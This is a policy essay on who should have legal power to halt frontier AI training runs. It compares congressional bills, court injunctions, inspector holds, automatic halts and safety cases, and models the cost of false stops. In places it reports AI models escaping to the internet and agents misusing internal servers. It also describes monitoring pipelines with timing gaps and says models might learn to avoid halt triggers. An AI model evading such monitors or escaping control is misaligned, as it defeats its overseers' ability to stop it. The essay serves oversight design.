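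The bill would also make orders more visible than the June order was. Congress would receive a copy of each one within three days, and the secretary would have to publish final orders with sensitive details removed.

It is less clear whether the secretary could let staff use the power. Under the bill, the authority "is vested in the Secretary", who must consult a new under secretary for AI security but does not need that person's agreement. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington held that officials can normally pass a statutory power to their subordinates unless Congress has shown that it intended otherwise. The bill's wording could be read as showing that Congress intended only the secretary to use the power, or merely as denying the under secretary a veto. If Congress wants a duty officer to be able to halt a run on a Sunday morning,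 writing this into the law would be safer.

Under the bill, the people closest to a training run could report a risk but could not halt the run. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed private evaluator, who could see their records at any time. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days, so a report on a similar attack could meet that deadline and still arrive after the attack had ended. The bill would also stop any other federal official from restricting a frontier model on these grounds, which rules out a separate inspectorate with its own power to order halts.

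### The other proposals in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the decision to the secretary of homeland security, who would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and the secretary could order them to slow or shut down a system, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists two triggers: a loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

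The second trigger's damage threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but it applies only after the harm has happened. The first could allow much earlier action, though it is uncertain whether it would cover a training run. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the orders as aimed at deployed models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the homeland security department, would write the rules on which models and incidents count, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Technically, an order to stop a model's output would stop an RL run but not pretraining.

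Under a third plan, Congress would decide in advance. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban the development and deployment of "artificial superintelligence", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). They had not introduced it by mid-September. Their summary defines superintelligence as systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans. The bill would put the responsibility on elected politicians, but someone would still have to judge whether a particular run fell under the ban, and inspectors have no agreed way to measure when a half-trained model matches human cognitive performance.

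Politico reported in October that Anthropic's representatives had been showing members of Congress the company's own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays that the harm would have to be on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act and that evaluators would have the same 72 hours to report it. But the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

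| Power | What triggers it | Who decides | Who can check the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | National security concerns, with no published reasons | Commerce secretary | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce secretary | An expedited hearing, then federal courts |
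| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Homeland security secretary | Reconsideration of the order |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk on the FRONTIER Act's scale | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The judge, before any halt |

Each secretary's order would need penalties large enough to make a company obey. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and the AI Kill Switch Act allows up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. The idle chips in the example cost $4.8 million a day. A company that expected to lose more than $5.2 million a day in profit on top of that would save money by ignoring the halt and paying a single $10 million fine each day. The FRONTIER Act also makes wilful violations a crime, and executives would find the risk of prosecution harder to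 accept than a fine.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to committees on 23 July, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the Kill Switch bill as in committee too. Senators then left for the election recess without advancing a broad AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

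Senate leaders have also discussed an arrangement closer to an inspectorate. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the commerce secretary might get power to send government auditors to test companies' products. The negotiators were considering a role for federal courts in blocking a release, so the auditors would probably supply evidence but not order the block themselves.

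### Asking a judge

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. In such a case the state can ask for an order, but a judge decides whether to grant it. A judge asked to stop something before trial usually weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

A judge has no financial interest in the run and takes no orders from the president. The company gets a hearing, normally before it has to stop, and the judge must give reasons. But voters cannot remove a federal judge, who holds office for life, so political responsibility rests mainly with whoever asked for the order. California voters elect the attorney general, who normally brings the state's lawsuits, so they can punish one who sued too readily or not at all.

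Courts are best suited to dangers that develop slowly. In an emergency a judge can grant a temporary order within hours without hearing from the other side, but lawyers first have to turn the logs into evidence that someone with no technical training can follow. An AI agency that had to go to court first, as OSHA does, would struggle to stop a model that was already acting outside the company.

Congress could also limit what states can do. The FRONTIER Act would bar new state rules on transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. It would leave in place laws that apply to businesses generally, so a state could still sue under an ordinary consumer law, for example. The emergency halt orders proposed in California's November report do not clearly fall into either group, so a court would probably have to decide whether the state could use them. The Senate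 negotiators were considering a provision to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

### Whether the law allows an inspector to order a halt

The US Constitution allows officials below a cabinet secretary to make some decisions of this kind, but it limits how Congress can give them that power. The first limit is on who can appoint them. A federal official with enough authority is an "officer of the United States". The president must appoint the most senior officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers. An agency can choose who hires its ordinary employees.

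In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that in-house judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, were officers because they held permanent posts and had significant discretion in running hearings. Commission staff had chosen the judge who heard the case against Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, so Lucia won a new hearing before a different judge.

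An AI inspector with a permanent post and discretion to stop a run costing $200,000 an hour would plausibly be an officer too. Inspectors under the 1977 Mine Act are authorised representatives of the labor secretary. They have been closing mines for decades, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether they are officers. An AI agency could easily avoid the question by having the commerce secretary formally appoint each inspector. If its personnel office appointed them instead, a company could try to have a halt cancelled on that ground alone, even if the danger was real.

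The second limit concerns review. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by the commerce secretary had too much power for inferior officers, because they could cancel a patent and no superior in the executive branch could reverse them. The Court solved the problem by letting the director of the Patent Office review their decisions. A presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate would similarly need to be able to reverse an inspector's halt.

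Patent judges still decide first under *Arthrex*, so a superior does not have to approve a decision beforehand. So an inspector could probably stop a run at once, provided a suitable superior could restart it. Under the FRONTIER Act, that superior would have to be the secretary, because the secretary alone would appoint the under secretary for AI security, without a Senate vote.

Inspectors are harder to protect from dismissal because they need a superior. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a board that inspects audit firms. Its members could be removed only for good cause, by commissioners who had the same protection. The Court struck down this double protection because it left the president with too little control. An inspector who answered to a freely removable secretary would have only one layer of protection. That is legally safer, but the Court has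 since become more sceptical of such protections in general.

### Halting before a hearing

A company would also argue that stopping its run before a hearing violated its right to due process. The best answer is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). Under a 1977 law on strip mining, federal inspectors could order an immediate stop if a mine put the public in imminent danger or threatened serious environmental harm. A lower court had found this unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court disagreed because protecting the public can justify acting before a hearing.

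The Court accepted that inspectors would sometimes be wrong. It asked whether the procedure was fair, and found that the law described the danger specifically enough to limit an inspector's discretion. A mine operator could also get a prompt review, including a decision within five days on a request to temporarily suspend the order.

An AI law modelled on that one would need a similarly specific trigger and quick review. "An unexplained connection to the internet" leaves an inspector less room for arbitrary decisions than "conduct that appears dangerous". Quick review matters more for longer halts, because a company that loses 45 days before anyone hears its objection has a much stronger complaint than one that loses an hour. The FRONTIER Act may therefore need its expedited hearing for courts to uphold its provisional orders.

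### Why private evaluators can only report

Giving the same power to a private evaluator such as METR or Accenture would be legally riskier. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal help set wages and hours for their competitors. Private groups can assist the government if officials keep control. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court accepted an arrangement in which a private company ran a fund for telephone and internet access but the Federal Communications Commission made the decisions.

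A closer comparison is *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA, a private organisation that regulates brokers, wanted to expel Alpine, a brokerage, through an expedited procedure. In a preliminary ruling, the appeals court in Washington said FINRA could not do so until the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would probably have destroyed Alpine's business before any government official considered the case.

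A two-hour halt does far less damage than expulsion, so a court might allow a private evaluator to order one if an official reviewed it immediately. But it is safer to have evaluators report and the government or a judge decide, as the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft propose. These cases do not prevent a company from agreeing by contract to let an evaluator stop its runs, but the company could refuse to renew the contract, so it would be a poor substitute for a public power.

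### An official whom voters can remove

A long halt can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, help one company against another and affect competition with China. The country has to make a political choice about how much of that to accept to reduce a risk, and technical experts have no special claim to make it. Congress knows whom to question if a secretary has to sign the order. Otherwise, an inspector decides alone, and the secretary can take credit for a good halt or blame the inspector for a bad one.

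Voters still have only indirect control over a secretary. They can't remove the commerce secretary, only the president who chose that person, and they vote on many other issues at the same time. Trump cannot be elected again, so voters could punish his party but not him.

In June, calls from companies helped bring about a restriction, whereas the usual fear is that a company will lobby a senior official to prevent a halt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent a weekend trying without success to have the restriction reversed. An inspector at Anthropic would not have taken calls from Amazon's chief executive. Before ordering anything, the inspector might also have tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done, though one who believed the danger was urgent might not have waited for the results.

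A secretary also has to keep the president's confidence. On 14 September Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. He also suggested that existing law was adequate, so he probably would not sign any of these bills. On 29 September he and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it gives no official the power to halt a run.

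Trump approved the action against Anthropic even though he opposed a general slowdown. The company was already in a dispute with his administration over military use of its models, and Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled it out for that reason. Officials told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain the choice without any ill will. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right because the government never published its reasoning.

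A political appointee may therefore be too quick to stop a company the president dislikes and too slow to stop one he favours. The second mistake is harder for the public to see, because the FRONTIER Act's three-day notice to Congress applies to orders the secretary issues, not to evaluators' warnings the secretary ignores.

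## Ways to divide the power between inspector and agency

A secretary can make the mistake of ignoring an evaluator's warning, and an inspector can make the opposite mistake of halting a harmless run. Officials in the earlier cases made both kinds of mistake.

| Case | Who could order a stop | How fast | What went wrong | Who reviewed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's incidents, July and September 2026 | OpenAI's staff | 5.5 hours and about 2.5 hours after an alert | Let a suspicious evaluation continue in June; stopped the September run late | OpenAI, with a limited outside investigation of the July attack |
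| Embedded evaluation, from late 2026 | The AI companies; evaluators only report | Weeks or months for a report | Too early to tell | Nobody outside the companies |
| US mines | Each inspector, alone | At once | Some orders followed a colleague's rule of thumb | A judge, then an independent commission |
| Davis-Besse reactor, 2001 | NRC commissioners, or a director acting for them | Months of talks, then about two days | Let a badly corroded reactor keep running | The Inspector General and GAO, afterwards |
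| Silicon Valley Bank | Federal Reserve supervisors | Over six months on an unfinished agreement | Saw the risks but acted too late | The Fed and GAO, after the bank failed |
| Gujarat factories | The state pollution board; auditors only report | Yearly audits | Factory-paid auditors falsely passed 29% of readings | Engineering colleges, during the experiment |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Commerce secretary, with the president's approval | About a day to act, 18 days to lift | May have withdrawn a model over flaws that weaker ones could find | No court ruled on it |

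We can't tell from these cases who errs most often, because most of the cases became known through a disaster or a dispute. But the mine inspector's power, the fastest of these, also had the most established review.

### When an immediate halt is worth its cost

Suppose an inspector sees an alert, and the agency's leaders need two days to decide what to do about it. The inspector could halt the run until they decide, or let it continue. Which is cheaper on average depends on five quantities:

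- q, the chance that the alert is true
- L, the loss if the danger is real and nobody stops it in time
- h, the hourly hazard, or the rate at which a real danger turns into that loss
- t, the number of hours the leaders need
- c, the cost of each hour of halt.

If the danger is real, the chance that the loss occurs before the leaders decide is 1 − e^(−ht). An immediate halt removes that chance. It wastes c × t if the alert is false. Idle time during a real danger doesn't count as waste, because the leaders would have wanted the halt anyway. An immediate halt therefore beats waiting when

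q × L × (1 − e^(−ht)) > (1 − q) × c × t

With q = 5 per cent, h = 1 per cent an hour, t = 48 and c = $200,000 (the earlier figure for a run on 100,000 chips), a real danger has a 38 per cent chance of causing the loss within the two days. The left side is about 0.019 × L and the right side is $9.1 million, so the halt is worthwhile if L exceeds about $480 million.

The table gives the smallest loss that would justify a halt for other values of q and t.

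| Chance the alert is true | Leaders need 1 hour | Leaders need 48 hours | Leaders need a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | $4.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 5% | $380 million | $480 million | $780 million |
| 20% | $80 million | $100 million | $165 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $25 million | $41 million |

The quality of the alert matters much more than how quickly the leaders respond. Cutting their response time from 48 hours to one lowers the threshold by only a fifth, because a shorter wait reduces idle time and danger almost equally.

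Faster leaders do make the inspector's power less valuable. If L is $1 billion and q is 5 per cent, being able to halt at once saves an average of $9.9 million per alert when leaders take 48 hours, but only about $300,000 when they take one hour. Governments have sped up urgent messages before. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes CRITIC, a system the US set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But after an alert was delivered, an agency head would still have to understand it and decide.

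At q = 5 per cent, there are 19 false alerts for every true one. If each alert halted the run for 48 hours, false alerts would idle it for 38 days per real danger. At 0.5 per cent, the rate in the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, they would idle it for more than a year, and no company could train a model that way.

Slow restarts also raise the threshold. If clearing a run to resume takes an extra day after each false stop, the loss has to exceed about $720 million, and if it takes an extra week, about $2.2 billion.

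The threshold falls sharply if the inspector can lift a halt early. Suppose the inspector rules out false alerts after an average of two and a half hours and keeps the run halted only when the danger is real. A loss of $25 million would then justify halting. A milder order also lowers the threshold, which is proportional to c. If cutting the model's network access costs a tenth as much as stopping the run, the threshold drops from $480 million to $48 million.

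The hazard, h, is higher in reinforcement learning with tools than in pretraining. If a real danger takes 11.5 hours on average to cause the loss, about the pace of the attack on Hugging Face, h is nearly 9 per cent an hour and the threshold falls to about $185 million. If it takes three months on average, as it might with an unfinished model in pretraining, the threshold is $8.3 billion and the inspector should nearly always wait for the leaders.

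The model assumes that the leaders then decide correctly. If they wrongly restart half of the dangerous runs, halting early only postpones the harm in those cases, and the threshold roughly doubles to just under $1 billion. An inspector's halt would have had limited use at Davis-Besse if the same director had reviewed it a day later.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows L, the size of the loss. At $1 billion, the damage threshold in the FRONTIER Act, an alert with a 2.5 per cent chance of being true would justify a two-day halt. At $100 billion, a 0.025 per cent chance would be enough. An inspector who expects a catastrophe could therefore justify halting almost any run, while one who thinks such fears are exaggerated would halt almost none. The law should specify what justifies a halt, so that less depends on each inspector's guess about L.

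### Reports that leaders have to answer

An inspector who can only report can't wrongly halt a training run alone, and has less to gain from threatening a company. OpenAI's outside assessors work this way. Reports can still have an effect through publicity. According to Boise State Public Radio, a recent report about Anthropic using AI to speed up its model development raised concern among researchers about AI building its own successors. But publicity takes weeks to work, and leaders can ignore an unpublished report.

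A law could require the agency's leaders to answer every request for a halt in writing within, say, four hours. If they refused, they would have to give reasons and send a copy of the refusal to an independent auditor. A signed refusal would have made the poorly documented decision at Davis-Besse much easier to review.

The weakness is that the model keeps running for those four hours. In the example, with L at $1 billion, the expected loss from waiting four hours is about $2 million per alert, compared with $19 million for 48 hours. Leaders could also meet the deadline by sending a standard refusal, particularly if requests came every day.

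The law also has to specify what happens when nobody answers an inspector. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate powerful models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the centre could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would therefore have little power over companies. A deadline for answering an inspector would have the same defect if the training run could continue whenever the leaders failed to reply.

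### Holds that lapse

A temporary hold lets the inspector halt a run at once but makes the agency's leaders responsible for any longer halt. The hold ends after a fixed time unless a higher official confirms it. In the example, a false four-hour hold costs $800,000, so 19 of them cost $15 million, compared with $182 million for 19 two-day halts.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes a similar system for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could have a training run halted immediately. The request would go to a single contact, a senior employee whose only role would be to carry it out. The role would rotate, and whoever held it would avoid interacting with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people.

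The person who asked for the halt might then have an hour to justify it to two internal safety teams. If the teams found the threat credible, they would refer the case within several more hours to the project's board and a senior official in the executive branch. Longer halts would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final say.

The hold has to be long enough for someone to make an informed decision. An hour is enough to check whether a model has reached the internet, but probably not to find out what it did there. A longer hold delays training more when the inspector is mistaken, and gives leaders less reason to hurry.

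A hold can also lapse because nobody at the agency answers the phone on a Sunday night, and a run with a real fault then starts again. If the run instead stays halted until somebody answers, a slow agency can extend a four-hour hold to a week. Under either rule, the agency needs a duty officer who can confirm or lift the hold at any hour, and a record of the reasons. The law should also stop an inspector from issuing repeated holds on the same facts, as the FRONTIER Act would do for the secretary's provisional orders.

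### Two inspectors together

Requiring two inspectors to agree would greatly reduce false stops if they judged independently. The better-informed inspector in the earlier example ordered about 50 false stops in 1,000 alerts. Two such inspectors who had to agree would order two or three, but they would act on 81 per cent of real alerts instead of 90 per cent.

If either could act alone, they would catch 99 per cent of the real alerts but order 97 false stops.

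Two inspectors at the same company would make many of the same mistakes, because they would read the same logs and ask the same engineers to explain them. An inspector who had become too friendly with the company could also block every halt. The second inspector would be more useful at the agency's headquarters, or at another developer, with direct access to the logs.

Staffing is another problem, because a second post at each company would double the earlier estimate to at least 50 people for five companies. Sharing an on-call second inspector among several companies would require fewer people, but the inspector might be slower to respond.

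When two inspectors disagree, the agency could review the case afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the NRC's process for differing professional opinions, in which a panel of three reviews a technical dispute. The panelists ideally come from outside the objector's chain of command, and the objector can appeal. This process would be too slow to decide an urgent halt, but the agency could use it to find out whether one inspector kept blocking sound requests.

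### Automatic halts on agreed conditions

A company and an agency could agree before a run starts on the conditions that will stop it. Software would then halt the run without anyone having to judge how dangerous the model was. For OpenAI, one suitable condition would be any connection to the live internet. The company says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, so a connection would mean that a safeguard had failed.

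Whether a condition works can depend on its exact wording. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that in September OpenAI published guidelines under which a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule would probably not have stopped the run that escaped on 20 September, because someone had begun reviewing the alert, though nobody resolved it. A rule that halted any run whose alert was still unresolved after 30 minutes would have covered this case, provided the automatic stop had worked.

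Automatic halts also depend on the monitoring that triggers them. In the system OpenAI described in August, small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which read the model's actions and reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Its staff then have another 30 minutes to dismiss the alert, so even when everything works, a model might act for an hour before anyone stops it.

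Software can halt a training run only for dangers that somebody anticipated. A halt condition based on internet access won't trigger if agents misuse a server inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did in May. A model could also learn to avoid whatever triggers the halt. If a condition stops harmless runs too often, the company has a reason to loosen it.

Under this design, an inspector could still run surprise drills, check whether any model was running outside the system, and halt a run by hand if the automatic stop failed. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of how its Control Room switch performs under different conditions. The Insider reports that OpenAI itself regularly looks for models running outside Control Room.

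### Approval before a run starts

Leaders have much more time to think before a run than during one. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI conceded that it can't yet make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

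IT之家 reports that under the guidelines, several senior managers, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and their response to any incident, partly through their performance reviews.

OpenAI has since connected these approvals to its technical controls. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case linked to it. If a law gave a public agency final approval, the agency could use the same link to keep a job from starting without its agreement.

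Requiring approval shifts the burden of proof to the company. At Davis-Besse, officials seem to have wanted proof of a leak before they would order a shutdown. With a safety case, the company has to show that it can operate safely, and doubt counts against continuing.

But an approved run can still go wrong. OpenAI believed its model could not reach the live internet, and a leader who shared that belief would have approved the run in which the model escaped on 20 September. Somebody still needs the power to halt a run when one of its assumptions fails. Approvals can also become routine, especially if the agency has too few experts to challenge the company.

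Another objection is that good safety cases may not be possible yet. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this for models much more capable than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A supermajority of her project's board would have to approve starting pretraining, moving on to later training, using the model internally, or giving it new permissions. At a private company with rivals, a rule that strict might amount to an indefinite halt, which elected politicians should decide on, not an inspector.

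OpenAI now wants industry-wide limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further, starting with how well people can monitor the model. The company has not said where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

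### A pause written into an auditor's contract

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that AI developers pause together when one of them finds that a model has dangerous abilities. In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, Schuett suggested that several developers could hire the same auditor and write the pause into their contracts. A failed test would trigger the pause, and the length of the pause would not be fixed in advance.

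This could happen without a new law. It also answers the objection that a company loses ground when it halts alone, since a shared auditor could trigger pauses at several companies. Schuett thought a direct agreement between companies to pause would probably break antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, but that a common auditor might be less of a problem.

He named poor tests as the main obstacle. At the time, only a few dozen people could run the necessary evaluations, and the tests did not cover every danger. More groups do this work now, but a test can still miss a danger or exaggerate one, and a false alarm would stop several companies at once. If a stop costs each company $200,000 an hour, a two-day false stop at five companies would cost $48 million.

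The arrangement is also designed to respond to dangerous abilities found in tests, not to a model that is already breaking into other people's systems. A company could leave when its contract ended, and companies that never signed could keep training. Schuett did not want to rely on purely voluntary arrangements and expected that governments would eventually have to enforce the pauses.

### What supporters of on-site oversight want

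Several writers want outsiders or junior staff to have more power over training, but none of the proposals below would clearly let one public inspector at a private company halt a run alone.

Leicht lists "a red button" among the tasks of his embedded evaluators, but the government would have to decide each time whether to act, so the button would alert an official instead of stopping the run.

This would limit the harm a captured evaluator could do, though a captured evaluator might still never report a problem. Leicht expects evaluators to become tougher once the government guarantees their access, because the companies could no longer revoke it. He accepts that friendships would remain a problem and that officials would have to oversee the evaluators, which requires some of the expertise he thinks the government lacks.

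AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection" to verify a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Inspectors from both countries would work inside each other's AI companies. They could question staff, examine the hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of computing use. The article compares what inspectors could see to what a company's chief security officer sees, but they would not have "the powers of an operator" and could not change anything.

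Elsewhere, the same article describes inspectors "enforcing" limits on automated AI research and disallowing certain kinds of training. It does not explain how they would do this with read-only access, or who would order a run to stop. It probably means that inspectors would report a breach and their governments would act on it. A good reason not to let inspectors halt runs themselves is that Chinese and American inspectors could use that power to sabotage companies in each other's countries.

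Hastings-Woodhouse makes the strongest case for individual authority, arguing that the people working directly with a model will usually notice a danger first and that an organisation in a hurry tends to favour whoever is least worried. She compares her proposal to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line, and to airlines, which train junior crew to challenge their captains.

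She recognises that staff could use a false safety concern to sabotage the project, but requiring senior approval after an hour would limit the damage. Alternatively, staff could only request a pause, which the safety teams would have to review quickly. She thinks the choice depends on how fast people could lose control of a model. Some researchers fear that an AI could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. She calls this speculative but not thoroughly rebutted, and argues that the most cautious policy would let anyone on the project stop a run.

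But if control could vanish in minutes, a person reading alerts might be too slow as well, so her argument also supports automatic halts. Her comparison with workplace safety only partly supports her case because, as she notes, the Supreme Court's decision in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980) protects workers who refuse a dangerous task but does not let them stop the whole operation. Her staff would also belong to a government project with no domestic rivals, whereas an inspector's halt at OpenAI would help Anthropic.

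Others would spread the power within the company. An older online post, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, would require four groups to agree before a company took a risky step, and would give each group a "big red button" for emergencies. Pressing it would impose a halt until the company had considered the matter properly. The post cites the Challenger space shuttle, which NASA launched in 1986 although engineers had warned against it. Like the three reviewers who wanted to shut Davis-Besse, those engineers could advise but had no veto.

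Mowshowitz wants vetoes at many levels, over training as well as release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he welcomes the vetoes OpenAI proposed for its senior managers but would ideally give them to the board and members of the technical staff too, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it, so more cases would reach the people holding the vetoes.

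Each additional person with a veto makes the developer less likely to miss a necessary stop but more likely to halt a sound run. If five people each independently veto 5 per cent of sound runs by mistake, about 23 per cent of sound runs will receive at least one veto. With 20 people, the figure is 64 per cent. Letting everyone on the technical staff halt runs permanently would therefore make training very hard to finish, but letting them pause a run for an hour might be tolerable if they did it rarely.
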